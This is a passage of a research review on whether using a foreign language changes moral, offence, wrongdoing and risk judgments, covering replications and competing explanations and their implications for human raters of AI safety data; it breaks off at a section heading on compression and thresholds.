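Hu and colleagues list about a dozen other studies with null, mixed or reversed results and suspect publication bias in the field. The list is weak evidence of publication bias, because every study on it was published. But it does show that failures to find the effect are common, and several of the studies came after the period the meta-analyses cover, so an updated average would probably be lower.

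### Gambles, causes and uncertain outcomes

The evidence on risk and other biases is patchier. Circi and colleagues found that a foreign language reduces risk aversion, in line with the early betting experiments. Del Maschio and colleagues found no reliable difference between decision problems and moral dilemmas, but their scoring of the Asian disease problem does not isolate the framing effect, which is the difference between responses to its two versions. They counted only the readers of the version about deaths, and treated fewer gambles there as less bias. A group that preferred the sure option in both versions would therefore score as less biased, even if the wording affected its choices just as much.

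Results vary across studies. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which using a foreign language made no difference to gambling-related biases or to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. They cite others in which people reading in a foreign language were more likely to believe fake news. Białek (2023), in *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, cites a preprint by Borkowska and colleagues that reports no effect in gambles with incentives and odds expressed in words.

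The clearest failure to replicate concerns the illusion of causality, the tendency to see a cause where there is none. Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019) showed people records of patients with an invented disease, some of whom had taken an invented drug. Patients recovered equally often with and without the drug, but people reading in their first language tended to credit it with some effect. This tendency was much weaker in people reading in a foreign language. The difference was 1.4 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.8 in the other, which is very large for this field, and each comparison involved 40 people or fewer.

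Researchers in Padua repeated the second experiment in a preregistered study of 220 Italian speakers, half of whom did the task in English. Everyone saw 40 patient records, in which 15 of the 20 patients who took the drug recovered, as did 15 of the 20 who didn't. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the drug's effectiveness at 56 in Italian and 60 in English, so the illusion was slightly stronger in the foreign language. The data were about 14 times more likely if there was no difference than if the foreign language reduced the illusion, and they make a reduction of more than about two points implausible.

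This null result is much firmer than most in this literature because it excludes even a small benefit. The participants rated their English about as highly as those in the original experiment did. But they were older and more varied, and the original experiment had a separate first session, so the replication was not exact.

The dilemmas in most studies also state their outcomes as certain, though the outcomes of real decisions rarely are. In *Boundaries of the foreign language effect under conditions of uncertainty*, Del Maschio, Bellini and colleagues (2025) gave Italian speakers two moral dilemmas in Italian or English. Half of the participants read that the people involved "will" live or die, and the other half read that they "might". Everyone also answered two problems about whether to stick with a familiar option or try an unknown one. Among the 334 people analysed, language had no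 significant effect on either kind of choice, and the change from "will" to "might" made no reliable difference. People reported more distress in English than in Italian, the opposite of what we would expect if the foreign-language effect came from weaker emotion.

Del Maschio, Abutalebi and Sulpizio, who co-wrote this study, also worked on the 2022 meta-analysis, so they are unlikely to have been hostile to the effect. They now call for a general rethinking of it, but their moral result is weaker evidence against the effect than that suggests. It corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 1.2 in favour of utilitarian choices in English, with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.8, so it is compatible both with no effect and with the earlier average.

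### Explanations for the failures

The choice of dilemmas is a fair explanation for some of these null results, since the average effect is larger for personal dilemmas. Six of the eight dilemmas in Nadarevic and colleagues' first experiment came from a set based on real events, such as a debate about bringing an American doctor with Ebola home for treatment. They mostly involve decisions by officials and doctors, without the direct physical contact of the footbridge dilemma. But this doesn't explain all the null results, because Nadarevic and colleagues included the footbridge in both experiments and Hu and colleagues used 12 personal dilemmas. An effect that depended on scenarios like pushing someone off a bridge would also be less relevant to comparing chatbot answers.

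The number of dilemmas may also explain why some studies found no effect. Nadarevic and colleagues noticed that most of these studies used a long series of dilemmas, while the successful ones typically used only a few. People may react less emotionally as a series goes on, leaving little emotion for a foreign language to reduce. In an experiment by Chan and colleagues, Chinese speakers judged 39 dilemmas, and language made no difference except on the footbridge dilemma. The two Mannheim experiments also fit this explanation, since the results moved in the predicted direction only when people judged four dilemmas. But these experiments also differed in setting, sample and wording, and the 2025 study found no significant effect with just two moral dilemmas and two other problems. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by randomly assigning people to short and long series in both languages. If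 it is correct, there is less reason to worry about raters, who may judge hundreds of items in a week.

The participants may also have known the foreign language too well to show the effect. This objection is strongest for Hu and colleagues, whose participants had started learning Spanish at about seven on average and reported using it a good deal. In the second study, the group that worked in Spanish also rated their own Spanish higher than the other group rated theirs, possibly because weaker speakers had failed the entry quiz and dropped out. The objection is weaker for Nadarevic and colleagues, whose participants scored 73 in English and 90 in German on a vocabulary test in the first experiment, and 81 and 89 in the second. The English scores are good for a foreign language but well below native ones.

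Researchers proposed all three explanations after the results were in, and each narrows the claim. The University of Chicago's review chapter, *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, now describes the effect as dependent on context, improving decisions in some settings and worsening them in others. That may well be true, but researchers can test it only if they specify the contexts beforehand. Hu and colleagues did so, predicting more utilitarian choices in personal dilemmas, and the prediction failed.

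The evidence still suggests that using a foreign language slightly increases utilitarian choices on dilemmas like the footbridge, on average by perhaps five percentage points and quite possibly by less once unpublished failures are counted. It gives little reason to expect a similar shift on moral problems in general. A preregistered experiment could estimate the effect much more precisely by giving a single footbridge dilemma to about 2,100 people who had learned the foreign language in class, with half answering in each language. None of the experiments described here is nearly that large.

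## Why judgments might change: emotion, norms, deliberation or comprehension

Researchers disagree about what causes the foreign-language effect, and how it would change ratings depends on the cause. A rater who feels less revulsion at a text makes a different kind of mistake from one who misreads it. The four main explanations are that a foreign language might weaken emotion, make social norms harder to recall, encourage deliberation, or leave some readers unsure what the story says.

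### What each explanation predicts

Costa and colleagues favoured the emotional explanation. It draws on a theory that people refuse to push the man because of a quick emotional recoil, and accept pushing him when a slower weighing of costs and benefits prevails. Words such as "death" and "cancer" produce a smaller skin response in a language learned formally after the age of seven, according to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*. If a foreign language dulls the recoil, the shift should be largest where the recoil is strongest, and people who report less distress should be more likely to accept pushing him.

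The explanation based on norms comes from *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*. Children learn most rules of conduct as prohibitions on particular acts, and they learn them in their first language. People retrieve memories more easily in the language in which they formed them, so they might recall fewer of these prohibitions when using a foreign language. Few children hear a rule against flipping switches, which would explain why judgments about the switch dilemma don't change. The effect should also occur when people judge violations of familiar rules that provoke little emotion, such as keeping a lost wallet.

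People might deliberate more in a foreign language because reading it takes effort and slows them down, which could lead them to weigh outcomes more carefully. If so, they should care more about saving the five but be just as reluctant to harm the one.

Poor comprehension could change people's answers without changing their moral views. A reader who doesn't follow the story may guess, and guessing between two options moves the acceptance rate towards 50%. Acceptance would rise on the footbridge dilemma, where few people accept the sacrifice, and fall on the switch dilemma, where most do.

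### How much guessing would it take?

In Costa and colleagues' classroom experiment, 18% of students who read the dilemma in their first language said they would push the man, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. Suppose a share *r* of the foreign-language readers guessed and the others answered as they would have in their first language. Then 0.18 × (1 − *r*) + 0.50 × *r* = 0.44, so about 81% of the foreign-language readers would have had to guess. That much guessing would also have lowered acceptance on the switch dilemma from 81% in the first language to about 56% in the foreign one, but it was 80%.

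So guessing alone can't explain the classroom result. It more plausibly explains the smaller average effect in the meta-analyses. Only one reader in six would have to guess to raise acceptance on the footbridge from 20% to 25%. The same amount of guessing would lower acceptance on the switch from 81% to about 76%, a drop the classroom experiment could have missed.

Geipel and colleagues checked comprehension by asking participants, between the moral dilemmas, to choose between a train that would certainly arrive on time and a bus that might make them late for a meeting. Of the 156 people who answered in a foreign language in the first two studies, all but ten chose the train. Guessers would have chosen the bus about half the time, so ten such answers suggest no more than about 20 guessers, or 13%. In the first study, 73% would have had to guess to produce the rise from 12.8% to 40% on the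 footbridge dilemma. However, the train question itself mentions the reason for taking the train, so someone who had skipped the story could still answer correctly.

### Less distress, but not because of it more pushing

The same paper's second study tested the emotional explanation directly. In it, 152 Chinese-speaking students read the dilemmas in Chinese or English. Pushing the man was acceptable to 9.7% of those who read in Chinese and 22.2% of those who read in English, while about 57% of each group found flipping the switch acceptable. After each dilemma, students rated how upset, worried and sad it had made them, on scales from 1 to 7. Their distress averaged 5.38 in Chinese and 4.88 in English, and the gap was about the same for both dilemmas.

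A foreign language seemed to weaken emotion, but it did so on the switch dilemma too, where judgments stayed the same. Geipel and colleagues also tested for mediation, that is, whether the foreign language made students more willing to push by lowering their distress. Students reading in English rated the push 1.41 points more permissible on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for distress, the difference was 1.40 points, so distress explained practically none of it.

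This counts against the emotional explanation, but not decisively. Students rated their feelings after giving their judgment, which may have affected what they reported. They also reported more distress about the switch than about the footbridge, although the theory assumes that pushing a man is more upsetting. Perhaps the theory is wrong about that, or perhaps a question about sadness measures how people feel about the death rather than their horror at the act that causes it.

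Later studies have not settled whether emotion explains the shift. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, cite two more studies in which ratings of emotion did not explain it, and one by Kyriakou, Foucart and Mavrou in which emotion played a part in highly emotional dilemmas. Participants in that study used more emotionally charged words to justify their decisions in their first language, and these words were associated with more refusals. Physical measures may be more informative than ratings. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Moral judgments in a foreign language* (2026) announces a study in which bilinguals' brains responded to moral violations in a foreign language as if they were less severe. But a weaker brain response could reflect weaker emotion, weaker norms or a vaguer grasp of the sentence.

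Geipel and colleagues based their own explanation partly on a third study, in which about 70 German speakers rated four dilemmas in German or English. Besides the footbridge and switch dilemmas, participants judged whether someone short of money may keep the cash from a rich stranger's wallet and whether a parent may smother a crying baby to save a group hiding from soldiers. The foreign-language effect was statistically significant for the footbridge and the wallet but not for the switch or the baby. The researchers took the wallet result as a sign that norms matter more than emotion, since keeping the cash breaks a rule without being very upsetting.

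The pattern is too weak to support that conclusion. English raised the average rating by 0.51 points for the footbridge, 0.52 for the wallet and 0.45 for the baby, so the baby dilemma hardly differs from the two counted as successes. A test across the four dilemmas found no sign that the effect varied. The wallet result is still interesting because keeping the money benefits only the finder, so greater concern for the general good can't explain a more lenient view of it.

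### Separating two reasons for one answer

In the standard dilemmas, people might choose to push because they care less about harming the man or because they care more about saving the five. Process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski adapted to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these motives by presenting each dilemma in two versions. In one pair, a surgeon could end a coma patient's life support and use the organs for five other patients. In the incongruent version, the five will die without transplants, so concern for outcomes favours the harm but the rule against killing forbids it. In the congruent version, the transplants would only ease a long-term disease, so outcomes and the rule both count against the harm.

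The method assumes that people answer according to outcomes with probability U. When they do, they reject the harm in the congruent version and accept it in the incongruent one. The rest of the time, they reject harm in both versions with probability D, and otherwise accept it in both. The rejection rate should therefore be U + (1 − U) × D in the congruent version and (1 − U) × D in the incongruent one. Rearranging these gives the two scores:

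U = p(reject, congruent) − p(reject, incongruent)

D = p(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

U is the utilitarian score and D is the deontological score. If someone rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones, U is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and D is 0.60 / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.86.

The explanations predict different changes in U and D, except that weaker emotion and weaker norms should both lower D, so the method can't distinguish those two. More deliberation should raise U, and guessing should lower both scores. If the person in the example guesses 20% of the time, the rejection rates become 0.82 and 0.58, because half of the guesses are rejections. U falls to 0.24 and D to about 0.76, which makes the person appear to care less about both outcomes and harm. Yet acceptance in the incongruent dilemmas, the usual measure of the foreign-language effect, rises only from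 40% to 42%.

### What happens to the two scores

*Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies* (Muda, Niszczota and colleagues, 2018) compared Polish speakers who read dilemmas in Polish or English. Those who read in English scored lower on both tendencies. The researchers interpreted this as less concern for all the potential victims, both the one who would be sacrificed and the five who would be saved. Nadarevic and colleagues point out that the study found no foreign-language effect on the usual measure.

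Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, found much the same in six experiments with nearly 1,300 speakers of German, English or Spanish, who each judged 20 dilemmas. With the experiments combined, D was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the foreign language and U was 0.25 lower, though the fall in U was reliable in only three experiments. On the incongruent dilemmas alone, the difference between the languages was almost exactly zero.

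Hayakawa and colleagues concluded that people using a foreign language feel less rather than think more. The claim that they don't think more is well supported, since U did not reliably rise in any of the six experiments. But the claim that they feel less goes beyond the data, because the experiments did not measure emotion, and weaker access to norms or some guessing would also lower D. To screen for comprehension, the researchers had participants answer a question about a paragraph before they began and translate one of the dilemmas afterwards, and let them choose "I don't understand" for any item. These checks make heavy guessing unlikely, but participants who passed them could still have skimmed some of the later dilemmas.

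Hayakawa and colleagues suggested that U fell because reading in a foreign language uses up mental capacity that people need for weighing outcomes. In two of the three experiments where U fell, the drop was larger among people who rated their foreign language as weaker. But people with weaker language skills would also guess more often, so guessing could also explain this pattern.

Nadarevic and colleagues object that a study can't reveal the cause of the foreign-language effect if it doesn't find the effect. The objection has some force, because whatever lowers both scores in a long series of varied dilemmas may not be what makes people push the man in a single story. But if a foreign language does weaken both concerns, the two changes will shift the usual measure in opposite directions and can cancel out, so an unchanged measure doesn't show that language made no difference.

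### When comprehension varies

Kirova and colleagues did find the usual effect. They randomly assigned Russian-speaking students to read both versions of ten dilemmas in either Russian or English. In the final sample of 237, students accepted the harm in 42% of the incongruent dilemmas when reading in Russian and 50% when reading in English. D was about 0.35 standard deviations lower in English, and U was practically the same in both languages.

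Guessing alone would not produce that pattern, because it also lowers U. This makes the study the best evidence that a foreign language specifically weakens people's reluctance to cause harm. The evidence is not conclusive, because the estimate for U is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The students who read in English also took a standardized English test and rated how well they had understood each dilemma. Those with low test scores had a lower U than would be expected if they had read in Russian, while those with high scores had about the same U as expected. Test scores made no clear difference to D, which was lower in English for both groups. The 2026 review chapter from Chicago lists this study among those in which both kinds of response fell, but U fell only among students with low test scores. Neither the age at which students had started English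 nor the number of years they had studied it made a difference to U or D.

The comprehension ratings averaged 9 out of 10, but students who reported understanding the dilemmas better scored higher on both U and D, as we would expect if the others sometimes guessed. Kirova and colleagues suggest that incomplete comprehension, rather than the foreign language itself, may cause the effect. This explanation doesn't fit their main result well, because poor comprehension should have lowered average U too. The students who read in Russian did not rate their comprehension, so we can't tell whether people who feel sure of a text also answer more consistently in their first language, as they might if conscientious students tend to do both.

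### Adding a preference for doing nothing

Process dissociation also can't distinguish someone who dislikes intervening from someone who objects to harm, because refusing to harm in its dilemmas always means doing nothing. The CNI model adds dilemmas in which a moral norm calls for action. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each basic story comes in four versions. *Beyond Trolleyology* illustrates them with a hospital director whose patient, a foreign student with an immune deficiency, has caught a contagious virus.

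| Proposed action | Danger to others from the virus | Consequences favour | Norm favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the student a medicine that stops the spread but will kill her | Death | Acting | Not acting |
| Give the student the same medicine | Stomach cramps | Not acting | Not acting |
| Take her out of quarantine for treatment at home that will save her life | Stomach cramps | Acting | Acting |
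| Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment | Death | Not acting | Acting |

The model assumes that people follow the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action otherwise. Researchers find the values of C, N and I that best reproduce people's choices across the four versions. An I above 0.5 means a general preference for doing nothing.

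Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski applied the CNI model in 2019 to 634 Polish students, who read the dilemmas in Polish or in English, German, Spanish or French. Nadarevic and colleagues report that the usual measure again showed no effect, but sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to norms (N) were lower in the foreign languages, by 0.27 and 0.29 standard deviations respectively. The preference for inaction didn't change, so a greater general readiness to act does not seem to explain the results.

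Guessing could explain them, though. It lowers C and N just as it lowers U and D, and it moves I towards 0.5. Guessing would be hard to detect from I, because the change is small and I is the least reliable of the three measures. With C at 0.2, N at 0.4 and I at 0.6, guessing on a fifth of the dilemmas would move I only to about 0.57. When the same people took the test a month apart, their two scores for I correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N.

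Other studies using this approach have produced different results. Hennig and Hütter (2021) used a variant of the model and found lower sensitivity to norms in a foreign language but no change in sensitivity to consequences. Nadarevic and colleagues found no reliable difference in any of the three quantities in their first experiment. In their second, C was higher in English, as the deliberation explanation predicts, but the model fitted those data poorly.

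| Study | Concern about harm or norms in the foreign language | Concern about outcomes in the foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Muda and colleagues | Lower | Lower |
| Hayakawa and colleagues, six experiments combined | Lower | Lower |
| Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski | Lower | Lower |
| Kirova and colleagues | Lower | No clear change overall |
| Hennig and Hütter | Lower | No clear change |
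| Nadarevic and colleagues, first experiment | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, second experiment | No clear change | Higher |

Deliberation has the least support of these explanations, with one positive result against several null or opposite ones. Hu and colleagues' finding that people reading in Spanish took longer but made the same choices also counts against it. Even if people did deliberate more, this might not have the predicted effect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, which pools several studies, reports that people who reflect more are slightly more sensitive to both consequences and norms.

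A lower D or N doesn't show that emotion is the cause. *Beyond Trolleyology* warns that the model's parameters describe patterns in people's answers, not the mental processes behind them. People with more empathic concern score higher on N but not reliably higher or lower on C, which is some indirect evidence that feeling plays a role. But this difference between people tells us little about what happens when one person changes language.

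### Weaker concern for everything

A foreign language could weaken both the urge to avoid harm and the urge to save lives and still lead more people to push the man. Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an invented example in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral when judged*. In an indirect dilemma like the switch, both urges have a strength of 8. In a direct dilemma like the footbridge, the urge to avoid harm rises to 10, while the urge to save lives stays at 8. If a foreign language weakens every urge by 25%, both fall to 6 in the switch dilemma and remain balanced. In the footbridge dilemma, they fall to 7.5 and 6, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.5 and a few more people push.

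The example depends on the urges being evenly balanced on the switch, but 81% of students in Costa and colleagues' classrooms accepted the sacrifice there. If the log odds of each answer are proportional to the lead of one urge over the other, weakening both urges by 25% would raise acceptance of pushing from 18% to about 24% and lower acceptance on the switch from 81% to about 75%. To raise acceptance of pushing to 44%, the urges would have to weaken by about 84%, and acceptance on the switch would fall to 56%. Guessing would produce nearly the same figures. People whose urges are all weaker answer less consistently, so in a set of choices, a general weakening of moral concern looks much like noise.

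The experiment in the same paper doesn't clearly support the example either. In it, 103 Tanzanians judged a man who had sacrificed one villager to save five from a stampede. They rated him about one point more moral on a ten-point scale when they heard the story in Swahili rather than in Chagga, their first language. The difference was not reliably larger when the sacrifice was more direct, but an experiment with so few people could easily have missed an increase.

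### Noise, bias and ratings

For AI raters, it matters whether a foreign language makes answers more random or shifts them in a particular direction, because pooling answers reduces random errors but not a shared bias. Suppose 90% of attentive raters would call a text harmful. If a fifth of the answers are random guesses, the share drops to 82%, but a majority vote would still be "harmful" about 91% of the time with three raters and about 96% with five. Independent guesses also tend to cancel out when a reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons. They weaken the preferences it predicts but don't reverse them.

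Suppose the shift is systematic, and 60% of raters would call a borderline text harmful in their first language but only 45% in their second. With three raters, the chance of a majority for "harmful" falls from 65% to 43%. With five, it falls from 68% to 41%, so adding raters widens the gap between the languages.

The right remedy for a systematic shift also depends on its cause. If a foreign language makes norms harder to recall, a written rulebook might largely solve the problem, because the rater can read the relevant norm. A rulebook would help less if the rater knows the rule but feels little when somebody breaks it, especially when the rater has to grade how severe a violation is. It is a separate question whether developers should want the first-language reaction.

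Poor comprehension can cause both random and shared errors. A tired rater who loses the thread of a long answer may guess, and the next rater will probably not make the same mistake. But three raters who have never met the expression "sleep with the fishes" may all fail to recognize it as a death threat, and a majority vote will then confirm the error. Developers can estimate guessing by including items with an obvious answer, like the choice between the train and the bus. To find shared misreadings, they would have to ask raters what the text means.

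## Judging offence, wrongdoing and danger in a second language

Safety raters, unlike people in the trolley experiments, judge how offensive, wrong or dangerous a text is. An offensive text insults or upsets people through its wording or its message. When raters judge wrongdoing, they assess how bad it was of somebody to do an act in the text. When they judge danger, they assess how likely something is to cause harm, and how much. A list of cleaning products that make a poisonous gas is dangerous but not offensive. An ethnic joke can be offensive even if it doesn't help anyone commit a crime. A news report of a murder describes a grave wrong but is usually neither offensive nor dangerous.

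Researchers have studied how people judge offence, wrongdoing and danger in a second language, mostly with one of two designs. Some studies randomly assign people to read the same material in either their first or second language. Others compare native speakers with non-native speakers, two groups that also differ in nationality and upbringing.

### Offence

The largest study of offence, *Thirty shades of offensiveness* (Dewaele, 2016), compared 1,159 native users of English with 1,165 non-native users. In an online survey, they rated 30 negative words from 1 to 5 on how well they understood each word, how offensive it was and how often they used it. Most of the words appeared in short exclamations such as "What an idiot!". The list ran from "daft" to "cunt" but left out racial words and words about sexual orientation.

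Non-native users rated 28 of the words as more offensive than native speakers did. (The paper's text gives the number as 29, but its table shows no difference for "shit".) The only word they rated as less offensive was "cunt", the strongest on the list. Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen non-native user would have about a 75% chance of rating "jerk" higher than a randomly chosen native speaker, with ties counting as half and 50% meaning no difference. The chance is about 69% for "bitch", 53% for "fucking hell" and 46% for "cunt".

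The result surprised Dewaele, because earlier research had found that swearwords feel weaker in a language people learned later in life. His possible explanation is that teachers warn students about such words, and students then group them all together as words to avoid. A reader could therefore label a word as highly offensive while feeling very little. Uncertainty about meaning explains the result less well. Both groups said they understood "stupid" and "arsehole" equally well, yet the non-native users rated both as much more offensive. The groups differed most in how well they understood "fruitcake", but their offensiveness ratings for it were among the closest.

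Nationality may explain some of the difference, since most of the native speakers were American or British and many of the others came from continental Europe. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, Dewaele found that American native speakers rated about a third of the words, including "jerk", as more offensive than British ones did.

Zingaretti, Garraffa and Sorace (2024), in *The impact of bilingualism on hate speech perception and slur appropriation*, found no such gap when the same people rated words in both languages. They recruited 43 Italians who had grown up in Italy and had lived in the UK for five years on average. On a nine-point scale, the median offensiveness of nine insults and slurs was 6.44 in Italian and 6.22 for their English counterparts, a difference that chance could easily produce. Using the same people removes differences in upbringing. But everyone rated the Italian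 words first and may have tried to be consistent, and with a sample of 43, a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations would often go undetected. English words seemed less offensive to people who had lived in the UK longer, as we might expect if classroom warnings wear off.

Slurs against social groups may behave differently from ordinary swearwords. In *Shucks! Language status modulates the offensiveness of swearwords*, Paradowski and Gawinkowska had 61 Polish speakers translate a passage full of swearwords into or out of English. The direction of translation affected the offensiveness of slurs but not of general swearwords. The researchers conclude that social norms matter more than emotional force, which fits the idea that people recall norms less easily in a foreign language.

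According to Zingaretti and colleagues, the students rated the English slurs as more offensive than the Polish ones, whether the translation was into English or into Polish. The students may have felt free to choose harsher slurs in English, which would suggest that second-language raters are too relaxed about slurs. Another possible explanation is that they rated English slurs as harsher than Polish ones of the same strength, which would suggest that second-language raters are too strict.

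### Wrongdoing

The evidence on wrongdoing comes mostly from randomized experiments. In *How Foreign Language Shapes Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested how people judge acts that are widely condemned but do little or no harm. In one story, a man cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it. In others, a brother and sister have protected sex once and keep it secret, a student copies answers in an exam, and a woman cuts up a national flag to clean the toilet.

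German speakers in Berlin rated the stories an average of 4.91 in German and 3.57 in English, on a scale from 0 (perfectly OK) to 9 (extremely wrong). Italian speakers in Trento gave them an average of 6.55 in Italian and 5.40 in English. In a third experiment, in Verona, reading in English lowered the ratings of the dog and incest stories from 8.47 to 7.75 but did not change the ratings of the exam and flag stories.

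The fourth experiment addressed two of the obvious objections. Its 74 participants, Italian students of German, were told that the stories took place in Italy and involved Italians, so those reading in German had no reason to picture foreigners. They also translated the stories to check that they understood them, and only two students got a story wrong. The average rating was still lower in German than in Italian (6.77 compared with 7.65). The students then rated 15 everyday violations, such as selling someone a defective car, and judged 13 of them less severely in German. Those reading in German were also less sure of their moral judgments.

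These effects are large, at about 0.6 to 0.85 standard deviations in the three experiments where ratings of every story shifted, whereas Zhu and colleagues' pooled estimate for everyday moral stories is 0.12, and the true effect may be zero. Averaging several stories per person makes the effect look larger by removing some noise. The experiments were also small, with 36 to 70 people in the main analyses, so they probably overestimate the effect.

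Using a foreign language can make moral judgments harsher as well as more lenient. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2016) separated the effects of intentions and outcomes in *Foreign Language Affects the Contribution of Intentions and Outcomes to Moral Judgment*. In the first experiment, 107 German and Italian speakers judged good deeds with doubtful motives, such as a fashion company giving to charity, possibly to increase its profits. They rated these deeds as morally better in English (6.56 out of 9) than in their first language (5.92). In the second, 144 Italian students judged kind acts that ended badly, such as a man giving his jacket to a homeless person, who is then beaten by people who think it was stolen. They rated these acts lower in English (6.87 out of 10) than in Italian (7.46). In both experiments, outcomes counted for more relative to intentions in the foreign language.

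A safety rater who gives less weight to motives in a second language might be harsher on a nurse who asks about lethal doses to prevent accidents, and easier on a flattering message that a fraudster means to use on a victim. This is speculation, because nobody in these experiments judged requests to a chatbot.

Woumans, Van der Cruyssen and Duyck (2020), in *Crime and Punishment*, used more serious and realistic material. They took four murder cases from a Belgian magazine and had 512 Dutch-speaking students in Ghent mark the severity of each on a line from 0 to 9. The students judged all four less severe in English, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. The drop was about the same whether the text called the killer "the wife" or "you", which is important because raters mostly read about what other people do.

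Non-native speakers of English translated the texts from Dutch, so the English versions may have been less vivid. Students also reported understanding them slightly less well, and in two of the four cases those who understood less gave lower ratings. The researchers adjusted for understanding and still found the difference. Translation is less likely to explain the results for the stories about the dog and the flag, because Geipel and colleagues wrote those in English and translated them into German and Italian.

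### Danger

In *The Effect of Foreign Language in Judgments of Risk and Benefit*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Savadori (2015) randomly assigned Italian speakers to use either Italian or English to rate the risks and benefits of 26 hazards, including air travel, pesticides and nanotechnology, on scales from 1 to 7. Among 92 students of English, the average risk rating was 4.23 in Italian and 4.03 in English, while the average benefit rating was 3.71 in Italian and 3.97 in English. In a second study with 120 adults, the average risk rating fell from 4.22 to 3.96 and the average benefit rating rose from 3.97 to 4.16.

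The changes were small, about a quarter of a point or less, and in each study only one of the two was statistically significant when the researchers compared people. But the pattern was the same in both studies. In the second study, the clearer change was that people reported more positive feelings about the hazards in English, although Hadjichristidis and colleagues had expected English to weaken negative feelings. The review chapter *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes similar results for health, with Chinese speakers judging flu, chickenpox and breast cancer less severe when they read about them in English.

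Rating the risk pesticides pose to Italian society is a different task from judging whether an answer about pesticides would help a poisoner. The second judgment depends on what the answer contains, what a reader could do with it and how easily they could find the same information elsewhere. A rater who worries little about pesticides may still recognize instructions for making poison, particularly if the guidelines describe what to look for.

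### Whether the findings share a direction

| Judgment | Study | Comparison | Ratings in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Dewaele | Native and non-native speakers | Higher for 28 of 30 words, lower for the strongest |
| Offence | Zingaretti and colleagues | Same people in both languages | No clear difference |
| Wrongdoing, mostly harmless acts | Geipel and colleagues | Random assignment | Less wrong |
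| Wrongdoing, murders | Woumans and colleagues | Random assignment | Less severe |
| Good deeds with mixed motives or results | Geipel and colleagues | Random assignment | Better or worse, in line with the outcome |
| Danger | Hadjichristidis and colleagues | Random assignment | Slightly less risky |

In the randomized experiments, people judged bad acts and hazards more mildly in the foreign language. Dewaele's study suggests the opposite, but it differs from those experiments in what people judged and in how it compared the languages, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. A randomized experiment on offensive texts would settle this, but none of the studies of offence was randomized.

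Offence may be different because judging it depends more on knowledge of the language. When people judge whether eating a dead pet is wrong, they can consult their own reaction, and a weaker reaction gives a milder rating. To judge whether "jerk" is offensive, they need some idea of how English speakers take it. Someone who lacks that knowledge may rate the word too high out of caution.

### Do second-language readers compress the scale?

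One pattern could reconcile these findings. If second-language readers distinguish less sharply between mild and extreme items, they will rate the mild ones too high and the extreme ones too low. Mild insults would then seem worse than they are, and murders less bad. In symbols, an item that gets a rating of *x* in the first language would get

*y* = *p* + *k*(*x* − *p*)

in the second, where *p* is the point on the scale that stays put and *k* is less than 1. With *p* = 5 and *k* = 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 10, a 9 becomes an 8 and a 1 becomes a 2.

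In Dewaele's survey, people who considered their English better gave higher offensiveness ratings to five words, most of them strong, and lower ratings to ten others, most of them mild. People therefore seem to use a wider range of ratings as they learn the language, although the correlations were weak (0.21 at most). Dewaele also describes an experiment by Jay and Janschewitz, who had 68 native and 53 non-native English speakers at a Californian university rate scenes in which somebody swears. The two groups gave similar ratings on average, but the non-native speakers' ratings covered a narrower range.

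*Understanding the impact of foreign language on social norms through lies* (Hu and Navarrete, 2024) compared black lies, which break social norms, with white lies, which conform to them. In a foreign language, people found black lies more acceptable and white lies less acceptable, so the gap between them narrowed. Similarly, in the experiment on doubtful motives, people using their first language rated plain good deeds, such as helping a mother with a pram, 1.1 points above good deeds with doubtful motives. In English, the difference was only 0.25 points.

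Non-native speakers' offence ratings in Dewaele's chart look more like a general rise that stops near the top of the scale than a compression of the whole scale. If they compressed the whole scale, they should overrate the mildest words most. But the chance that a non-native user gives the higher rating averages about 60% for the ten most offensive words and about 65% for both the middle ten and the mildest ten.

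The hazards provide a better test, because the researchers assigned the language at random and the list included both safe and risky items. If people had compressed the scale, the 26 average ratings would have been closer together in English. The confidence intervals in Hadjichristidis and colleagues' analysis of hazards allow a rough check, because they are wider when the ratings are further apart. For both risk and benefit, in both studies, the ratings were at least as spread out in English as in Italian, and compression by a quarter would have been obvious.

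The Berlin result doesn't fit compression toward the middle of the scale either, because the average rating began just above the midpoint of 4.5 and fell well below it. The murder ratings can't distinguish compression from a uniform drop, because all four were near the top of the scale and either effect would have brought them closer to the middle.

The language of the scale can also make ratings more extreme, which works against compression. In nine studies, De Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues (2011) found that people report more intense emotions when the rating scale is in their second language. *Interpreting foreign smiles* (2020) explains that a label such as "extremely sad" feels weaker in a foreign language, so people's feelings seem closer to it. In that paper's own experiments, however, Spanish speakers rated happy and sad faces much the same way in Spanish and English.

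The evidence better supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, that second-language readers may respond less to motives, excuses and norms without drawing weaker distinctions on every scale they use. The gaps that shrank, between black and white lies and between pure and doubtful motives, depend on the social meaning of an act. Rühle and Lev-Ari (2024), in *Do native and non-native speakers make different judicial decisions?*, report a similar result, although they compared different groups of people. Non-native speakers of English took less account than native speakers did of emotional circumstances that partly excuse a crime.

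### What compression would do to a threshold

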